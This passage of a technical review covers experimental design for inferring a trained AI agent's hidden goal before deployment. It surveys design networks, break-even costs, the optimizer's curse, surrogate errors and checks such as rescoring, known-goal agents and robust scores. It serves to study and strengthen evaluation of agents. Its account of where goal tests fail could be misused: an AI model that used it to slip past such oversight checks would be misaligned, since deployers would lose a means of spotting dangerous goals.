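*JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2026) jointly trains one network to choose the tests and another to interpret the results. A third network condenses the history into a list of numbers that the other two read. All three learn from the same error, which measures how badly the interpreting network identifies the true value after each test. For a list of goals, the interpreting network would be a classifier like the one in the coin test. The experimenter could read the goal probabilities after any test and stop once one goal was probable enough. Bracher and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed other methods on several benchmarks.

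An experimenter often knows something about an agent in advance, perhaps from its training or from tests of an earlier version. A design network trained with one set of prior probabilities cannot use this knowledge. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the network the experimenter's own prior probabilities and the results of earlier sessions as extra inputs.

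Such knowledge can be wrong, because the earlier version may have had a different goal. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a filter to exclude any outside knowledge that seems inconsistent with the results so far. During training, 70% of the earlier sessions come from a system similar to the current one, and the rest from unrelated systems. The filter learns to accept a prior if it gives the true value more probability than a uniform prior would, which for 20 goals means more than 5%.

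On four benchmarks, reliable outside knowledge sped up learning in the first few tests, and with unreliable knowledge the network did about as well as one without any. The filter excludes all outside knowledge until there is a result to compare it with, so the network always chooses the first test without it. That could be a real loss in a short session.

### Testing for a decision, within a budget

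Expected information gain treats every distinction between goals as equally useful. *ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) instead trains a design network together with a second network that makes a decision after the last test. Both are trained to reduce the expected loss from that decision. Training requires only simulated sessions and a loss function, with no estimate of the information gain.

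Suppose four goals are equally likely and one of them is dangerous. Deploying an agent with the dangerous goal gives a loss of 10, and rejecting a harmless agent gives a loss of 1. One test separates the dangerous goal from the other three, and another splits the goals into two pairs.

| Test | Information gain | Expected loss after the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0.75 |
| Separates the dangerous goal from the rest | 0.81 bits | 0 |
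| Separates the goals into two pairs | 1 bit | 0.25 |

The test with the higher information gain is worse for the decision. An experimenter deciding whether to deploy an agent should probably use the loss, though the result then depends on the penalty assigned to each mistake.

Tests can also differ in how much computing they need. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained design network only to suggest tests. A search then looks several tests ahead, simulates possible results, and chooses the best series that fits the remaining budget. Without the search, a network trained with no limits did poorly when a new limit ruled out many of its usual choices. For a coding agent, such a search could compare one task that takes hours with many short ones.

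### Moving the cost forward

These methods make choosing a test almost instant, but they still need surrogates. Before the first real session, the experimenter has to train the design network on simulated agents with every candidate goal, in every test it might choose. With 20 goals and 500 tests that each need separate surrogates, that still means computing 10,000 policies, but now all of them in advance, including those for tests that no real agent will take.

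The practice sessions also take many rollouts. *Optimizing Likelihoods via Mutual Information* (Zaballa and Hui, 2025) puts the training of Ivanova and colleagues' networks for the epidemic model at about 260 million simulator calls. Zaballa and Hui's method, which trains a model of the outcome probabilities instead of a critic, took about 5.1 million and gave more accurate results. However, its bound covers only one round of tests at a time, so it may not plan ahead as a design network does.

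In a goal test, each simulator call is one run of a surrogate. If a run in a small maze takes a millisecond, 260 million runs take three days on one processor. If the surrogate is a language model and each run takes a minute, 260 million runs take almost 500 years, and even 5.1 million take about ten.

### The break-even number of sessions

A session here means one agent going through a series of tests. Training a design network is worthwhile after this many sessions:

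break-even number = computing to train the network / computing saved per session

In Foster and colleagues' search for hidden sources, the network saves about 2.5 hours of computing per session, so it would make up for a day of training by the tenth session. For the questions about money, it saves 25 seconds per person, so making up for a day of training would take about 3,400 people.

For goal tests, whether a design network is worth training depends mainly on whether the tests are fixed. With a fixed list of 20 goals and 500 tests, the experimenter can run the surrogates once and store the results. Choosing the next test then takes no new rollouts and about 10,000 multiplications if each test has two outcomes. Looking two tests ahead takes about 10 million, which is still quick. A design network needs the same stored results for its training, so it saves no rollouts. Its only possible advantage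 is that it could choose better tests by looking further ahead.

The network can save rollouts if the experimenter invents new tests after every result. Suppose each session has ten tests, and before each one the experimenter considers 500 new mazes and runs 50 rollouts per maze for each of 20 goals. That takes 5 million rollouts per session. The table divides the training figures from Zaballa and Hui by this number. The last column counts policies instead of rollouts, assuming that every new maze needs its own trained surrogates. Under that assumption, the experimenter computes 100,000 policies per session, while the network needs a new policy for each simulator call in its training.

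| Training method | Simulator calls for training | Break-even, one surrogate network for all mazes | Break-even, separate surrogates for each maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaballa and Hui | 5.1 million | about 1 session | 51 sessions |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 to 100 million | 2 to 20 sessions | 100 to 1,000 sessions |
| Ivanova and colleagues | 260 million | 52 sessions | 2,600 sessions |

These figures are rough because the training counts come from problems with a few continuous unknowns, and we can't infer from them how many calls a goal problem would need. Using fewer rollouts on unpromising tests, as described earlier, could also multiply the numbers in the third column by about five.

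Few experimenters would run 2,600 sessions, but a study of a training method might run several hundred. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, for example, trained 512 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Training a design network is unlikely to be worthwhile for a single agent about to be deployed. The network must also be retrained, at least in part, whenever the list of goals or the surrogates change.

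Choosing the next test quickly also matters less with AI agents than with people. Foster and colleagues developed their method partly for surveys, where a participant won't wait long for the next question, but an experimenter can usually leave an AI agent idle overnight while a computer chooses the next test.

### Experiments designed to separate models of people

The uses of optimal design closest to goal testing come from research on human behavior, where the candidates are theories of how people choose. *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018) presents a way to find the version of an experiment that best separates competing models, and applies it to repeated games in which players lack some information. The models were simple reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked for them, and Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every player chooses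 the best strategy given their beliefs and the others' strategies. The learning model fit people's choices better in every version of the game.

This result shows which of the two models fit better, but not that people learn the way that model describes. A third model might fit better still, just as an agent's true goal might be missing from the experimenter's list.

*Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023), a tutorial, extends the approach to any model of behavior that researchers can simulate, including implicit models. The networks trained to find a good experiment also help researchers compare the models with the resulting data. The tutorial warns that the best design can be unexpected. In a goal test, an unexpected design might be a clever way to separate two goals, or it might exploit an error in a surrogate.

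Foster and colleagues' questions about money come even closer to goal inference, because how a person discounts delayed money is part of what they value. The network learned to ask questions for which the person is nearly indifferent between the two offers, so a small difference in discounting can change the answer. But the participants were simulated, and a short formula gave the probability of each answer. Predicting how an agent with a given goal will act in a new maze takes planning or training, so each practice session would need far more computing.

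None of the examples above uses a design network to find an AI agent's goal, and Zhao and colleagues mention no such use in their short review of the field. The active inverse reinforcement learning methods of Kleine Buening, Villin, Bajgar and their colleagues infer an agent's reward from chosen tests, but they compute the tests' scores during the experiment.

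## How choosing the best-scoring test favors surrogate errors

A test's score is its true information gain plus an error, because the surrogates used to compute the score never match the agent exactly. Even if the errors are negative as often as positive, a test is more likely to have the highest score if its error is positive, so the winning test's score is too high on average. A design network has the same weakness, because its training rewards it for choosing tests that look informative when surrogates take them.

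### How much too good the winner looks

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates of their values are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate.

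The disappointment grows with the number of tests compared. Suppose an experimenter scores 1,000 equally good tests, and the scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, so the winner's score is about 0.32 bits too high on average. Errors of this size are realistic. In the coin test, a single rollout's contribution to the score had a standard deviation of 0.89 bits, so averaging 80 rollouts leaves a standard error of about 0.1 bits.

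Proposed tests usually differ in quality, which makes the search worthwhile. Suppose there are 20 candidate goals, the true gains vary around 0.40 bits, and the gains and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The table gives averages when both follow bell-shaped distributions.

| Tests searched | Winner's score | Winner's true gain | True gain of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
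| 100 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The winner's score exceeds its true gain by 0.11 bits after a search of ten tests and by 0.27 bits after a search of 10,000. Still, the longer search finds a better test, and even the shortest search beats picking a test at random, which gives 0.40 bits. The overestimate shrinks when the tests' true gains differ more. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulation results in 2007, but they still found that the expected disappointment falls as the true values of the options move further apart.

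Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayes' rule, which they call "disciplined skepticism". For bell-shaped gains and errors, the adjustment moves each score toward the average:

adjusted gain = average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − average)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gains and σ that of the errors. In the example, both are 0.1, so a winning score of 0.86 becomes 0.63, which is the winner's true gain on average. If every score has the same σ, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking. If some scores are less reliable, it can. A score of 0.80 with an error of 0.2 becomes 0.48, while a score of 0.70 with an error of 0.1 becomes 0.55. The upper-confidence rule described earlier does the opposite and favors uncertain scores, because its purpose is to decide which tests need more rollouts. An experimenter should use the adjusted scores to decide which test to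 run on the real agent.

Rare, large errors do more damage than frequent small ones. Suppose the surrogates add a full bit to the score in 1% of tests and are accurate in the rest. About ten of 1,000 tests then have inflated scores, and the highest-scoring test is the best of those ten. Its true gain averages 0.55 bits, the same as the best of ten tests picked at random.

### Errors that more rollouts don't remove

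Errors caused by too few rollouts are easy to fix. With a hundred times as many rollouts, the error in each score falls from 0.1 to 0.01 bits, and the top score among 1,000 equally good tests is only 0.03 bits too high. Running new rollouts for the winner alone takes much less computing. Because the new rollouts weren't used to choose the winner, their average estimates its score without selection bias.

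*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of trusting noisy scores when choosing an experiment. In one problem, the experimenter divides 100 people between two versions of a product to learn how well each version works. Estimating a score for every possible division and taking the highest led to worse divisions than a method that spreads its choices over many designs and gradually concentrates on good ones. In a second problem, with a ten-dimensional design, a simple search fell short of the best design's score by 0.327 on average with 16 samples per estimate, and by 0.282 with 256. The gradual method fell short by 0.077 and 0.018, respectively.

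If a surrogate behaves differently from an agent with its goal, more rollouts only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise. The surrogate may differ because it has too much or too little skill, or because its random seed gave it an unusual habit. Such errors raise some tests' scores and lower others, but the experimenter runs only the tests with high scores, so a good test whose score is too low is never run.

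A useless test shows how large these errors can be. Suppose agents with goals A and B would behave in exactly the same way, so the true gain is zero. The surrogates also behave alike most of the time, but with probability d each produces some outcome that the other never produces. An experimenter who trusted the surrogates would expect such an outcome to identify the goal with certainty, which is worth 1 bit, and any other outcome to be worth nothing. With equal priors, the apparent gain is therefore

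d × 1 + (1 − d) × 0 = d bits

Here d is the total variation distance between the two predictions. The apparent gain from a test of two equally likely goals cannot exceed d, so the example is the worst case.

A small error at each step can make d large. Suppose that at every step each surrogate has a 2% chance of making an odd move that the other never makes, such as a pointless hop for A's and a pointless crouch for B's. The chance of at least one odd move in 50 steps is

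d = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

so a worthless test appears to give 0.64 bits and ranks above the coin test, which truly gives 0.397. The table shows the apparent gain for other error rates and lengths.

| Odd moves per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 bits | 0.39 bits | 0.87 bits |
| 2% | 0.18 bits | 0.64 bits | 0.98 bits |
| 5% | 0.40 bits | 0.92 bits | 1.00 bits |

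The error grows with the length of the run, so a search over tests of different lengths tends to pick long ones. Recording less of each run helps. If the experimenter records only which branch the agent takes, the data no longer include hops and crouches, and the useless test scores zero.

### What a bad choice costs

If the real agent never hops or crouches, its trajectory is equally probable under both goals. The experimenter has wasted a run but is no worse informed.

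Worse, surrogate errors can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the agent has the right-end goal and hops at 2% of its steps. The surrogate for the coin goal also hops at 2% of its steps, but the surrogate for the right-end goal hops at only 0.1%. Each hop then favors the coin goal by 20 to 1. Ten runs of 50 steps contain about ten hops, which favor the coin goal by about 840 million to 1 after accounting for the steps without a hop. The same surrogates were used to choose the test and interpret its result, so the interpretation repeats the error that led to the choice. This is more likely in the best-scoring test than in a random one, because differences like this between surrogates raise a test's score.

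The mistake can then affect later choices of test. If the experimenter is 99% sure of the coin goal, the coin test's score falls from 0.397 bits to 0.02. The experimenter will prefer tests that distinguish the coin goal from some other candidate, even though the coin test could expose the mistake.

### Experiments with wrong models

Statisticians have studied the same problem in Bayesian experimental design, where a model is misspecified if none of its settings matches the process that generates the data. A list of goals with faulty surrogates is misspecified even if it includes the true goal. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that the experimenter relies on the model twice, to choose the experiment and to interpret the result.

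In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated an experimenter who chooses where to measure a curve. When the experimenter's model could represent the curve, choosing points by expected information gain gave accurate predictions sooner than choosing them at random, and both methods ended up equally accurate. But when the experimenter fit a straight line to a curve that bends, the chosen points led to worse predictions than random ones. The more the true curve departed from the model, the more accuracy the experimenter lost.

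The harm came from fitting the wrong model to measurements that covered the range unevenly. For example, a straight line fitted to one part of a curve can be far off everywhere else. Earlier results couldn't have misdirected later choices, because in this kind of problem the best points to measure don't depend on those results.

A second simulation by Sloman and colleagues is closer to goal inference because it tried to infer what a person values. Each question offered a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, which the simulated person could accept or decline. The experimenter assumed that people follow expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The simulated people actually followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Asking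 the questions with the highest expected information gain led to worse predictions of the person's choices than asking random questions.

The damage was smaller when the model assumed more noise than there really was. In the curve-fitting problem, multiplying the assumed noise by ten eliminated the damage. Sloman and colleagues then kept the points chosen under the original assumption and increased only the noise level used to interpret the measurements. The improvement was almost the same, so nearly all of it came from interpreting the measurements more cautiously rather than from choosing better points.

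Choosing by information gain can still work well if the model is wrong only about noise. In a problem from Abdulsamad and colleagues, the experimenter correctly assumed that the data came from a line, but the data had more extreme values than the model allowed for. The average error in the estimated parameters was 0.26 with the chosen measurement points and 0.68 with random ones. In the problem of dividing people between two versions, where outcomes varied more than the model assumed, the errors were almost equal, at 0.106 and 0.109.

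Barlas and colleagues found a similar contrast when locating two objects from the signals they emit. A slightly wrong noise model did little harm, but when some measurements were corrupted, the standard method measured in the wrong places and failed to locate the objects. This is the best evidence here that a wrong model can misdirect later choices.

The harm therefore depends on what the model gets wrong. For a goal test, a beta that is slightly off resembles a slightly wrong noise model, and the experimenter can probably tolerate it. A surrogate that never learned to turn back toward the coin resembles the straight line, because no amount of data will correct its predictions. These studies measured predictions or estimates of continuous quantities, and none tried to pick one goal from a short list. Surrogate errors may do less harm with a short list, since the surrogates only have to be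 accurate enough for the true goal to beat the others.

### Choosing actively from the start

One experiment suggests that experimenters can be too cautious. The theoretical guarantee for the curvature score in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the warm-up described earlier, in which the learner goes through each environment in turn before relying on its estimate of the reward.

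The learner did better when it used the score from the first run, without a warm-up. When the training sets included some environments unlike any of the others, its loss in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 without the warm-up and 0.136 with it, with standard errors of about 0.0015. In an experiment with 100 random mazes, the learner without a warm-up needed 20 expert runs to match the result of taking the mazes in turn for 100 runs. With the warm-up, it caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues suggest that choosing by score may naturally start with whatever the learner knows least about, which would make the warm-up unnecessary.

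This result is good evidence that a poor early estimate of the goal needn't lead to poor tests. It provides little evidence about poor surrogates, because Villin and colleagues used environments small enough to plan in exactly, and their simulated expert followed the same maximum-entropy model that the learner assumed. Each new run therefore corrected the estimate, whereas observing more runs would not fix a faulty surrogate for the coin goal.

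### Rescoring the finalists

The simplest check is to score the best tests again with different surrogates. With 20 goals, rescoring the top 20 tests takes 400 new policies. If the new surrogates' errors are unrelated to the old ones, the original winner's new score is right on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the excess remains, so a winner first overrated by 0.32 bits is still overrated by 0.16 bits. Two surrogates trained by the same algorithm on the same reward are likely to share errors, so a planner is a better check on a trained policy than a second trained policy.

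Choosing the finalist with the highest new score repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. The largest of 20 independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits averages 0.19 bits. An experimenter who needs an unbiased estimate for the final choice has to score it a third time, which takes only 20 more policies.

Rescoring with a new pair of surrogates doesn't expose the error in the useless test with the hops and crouches. The new pair will have odd moves of its own, perhaps a pause for A's surrogate and a step back for B's, so the test again appears to give 0.64 bits. To expose the error, the experimenter has to run one pair and interpret its runs with the other. If the new surrogates are equally likely to hop and equally likely to crouch, the old pair's runs favor neither goal, and the apparent gain disappears.

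### Agents with known goals

The same idea works with agents trained for the purpose. The experimenter trains 20 agents with goal A and 20 with goal B, runs each once in the winning test, and uses the surrogates to guess its goal. Because the test is useless, the guesses will be right about half the time. If the surrogates were accurate and the test gave 0.64 bits, the guesses would be right 82% of the time, because they would always be right in the 64% of runs with a move that reveals the goal and right half the time in the rest. With 40 agents, the standard error for random guessing is about 8 percentage points, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

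This is the most convincing of the checks, because it tests the choice and the interpretation together. It would have caught the flaw in the early version of Højmark and colleagues' test, in which models trained to please different authorities all responded in much the same way. It also provides better predictions, because if 17 of the 20 agents with goal A go left, the experimenter can use that frequency in place of the surrogate's prediction.

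This check can fail if the known-goal agents share a weakness with the surrogates that the real agent doesn't have, which may happen if the experimenter trains both in the same way. For example, if neither the agents nor the surrogates can clear a hard jump that the real agent clears easily, an experimenter using the surrogates will infer the agents' goals correctly but may still misjudge the real agent's. The known-goal agents should therefore resemble the real agent in architecture, training levels and skill as closely as possible. Using such agents for all 500 tests would take too many resources, but the experimenter can use them for one or two finalists.

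### Penalizing disagreement within a goal

An experimenter can also build a check into the score by training two surrogates for each goal. If two surrogates with the same goal behave as differently as two with different goals, the difference probably has nothing to do with the goal. A simple version of the score is

penalized score = average apparent gain between surrogates with different goals − average apparent gain between surrogates with the same goal

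In the useless test, the surrogates for one goal have different odd moves, so the second term is also 0.64 bits and the score is zero. Averaging the predictions of ten surrogates per goal wouldn't fix this test, because each odd move would still appear under only one of the goals.

The penalty also works in the earlier 60/40 test, where the training seed determines which way a policy goes. The apparent gain averages 0.52 bits between surrogates with different goals and 0.48 bits between surrogates with the same goal, so the penalized score is 0.04 bits, close to the true value of 0.03 bits.

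The penalty is too harsh when agents with the same goal can reach it in different ways. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the coin and three others lead to the right end, and each surrogate always takes one route. The test identifies the goal perfectly, so the first term is 1 bit. But two surrogates with the same goal take different routes two-thirds of the time, so the penalized score is 0.33. If the experimenter records only the destination, the score rises to 1 bit. However, the experimenter has to know which differences are irrelevant, and computing the penalty takes twice as many surrogates.

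### Robust scores

Robust scores change the formula for information gain and require no new surrogates. Abdulsamad and colleagues imagine an opponent who distorts the model's predictions, within a limit, to make each test as uninformative as possible. The robust score is the gain that remains, with a charge for the size of the distortion:

robust gain = α/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ (Σ P(goal) × P(outcome | goal)^α)^(1/α)

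The outer sum runs over outcomes and the inner one over goals. The number α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the experimenter trusts the surrogates. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary expected information gain, and as α approaches 0, every test scores zero. The table applies the formula to the coin test and to the useless 50-step test.

| Trust in the surrogates (α) | Coin test | Useless test |
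|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.34 bits | 0.62 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.23 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.10 bits | 0.33 bits |

The useless test scores highest at every level of trust, and its relative lead over the coin test grows as trust falls. A mild distortion is enough to blur the coin test's predictions of 0.9 and 0.2. Removing the useless test's apparent information takes a much larger distortion, because each surrogate gives a probability of 0.64 to outcomes that the other rules out. A robust score of this kind protects against small errors spread over many outcomes, but not against confident errors.

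The method also changes how the experimenter interprets results:

P(goal | outcome) ∝ P(goal) × P(outcome | goal)^α

With an α of 0.2, the evidence from the ten runs with hops falls from 840 million to 1 to about 60 to 1. It still favors the wrong goal, because with equal priors this rule changes how confident the experimenter is but never which goal is most probable. The lower confidence is useful, though, since later tests can overturn odds of 60 to 1.

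In experiments, robust methods usually helped when the model was wrong and sometimes hurt when it was right. Barlas and colleagues use a more general version that replaces the outcome's probability with a loss function, so that suspicious data count for less. It did better than the standard method in most of their tests with corrupted data, but in a task of choosing when to measure drug concentrations, it learned more slowly when the model was correct. They note that there is still no good way to set its equivalent of α before collecting data.

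Another modified score comes from Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. They split a fitted model's squared prediction error into three parts:

error = (error of the best possible model)² + (distance from the best possible model)² + 2 × (product of the two)

averaged over the situations in which the model will be used. The last part is negative when the two errors point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Their score multiplies expected information gain by two factors, one that favors designs typical of later use and one that favors designs where the errors are likely to cancel. It predicted better than plain information gain and random choice in all three of their tasks with wrong models.

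Preferring typical situations suits prediction better than goal testing. In CoinRun, typical levels have the coin at the right end, so they can't show whether the agent wants the coin. An experimenter using this score would need to define "typical" by the situations the agent will face after deployment.

### Some tests chosen at random

Sloman and colleagues recommend including some exploratory trials alongside those chosen by score. Random choice doesn't use the scores, so it doesn't favor tests in which the surrogates are wrong. The information lost depends on how informative a random test is. With the gains in the first table, a random test gives 0.40 bits and the best-scoring of 1,000 gives 0.63, so choosing two of ten tests at random reduces the total gain by about 7%. In CoinRun, where a random level gives about 0.01 bits, the two random tests would give almost no evidence about the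 goal.

Random tests are still useful for checking the surrogates. Before each one, the experimenter lists outcomes whose combined probability is below 1% under every goal. If the surrogates are accurate, the agent will produce a listed outcome in three or more of ten tests only about once in 9,000 times. If it does so, none of the surrogates predict its behavior, and the experimenter should fix them before trusting any score.

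Passing this check shows only that the surrogates are adequate in ordinary tests. Choosing the highest-scoring tests favors those where the surrogates are wrong, so these tests still need the check with agents whose goals are known.
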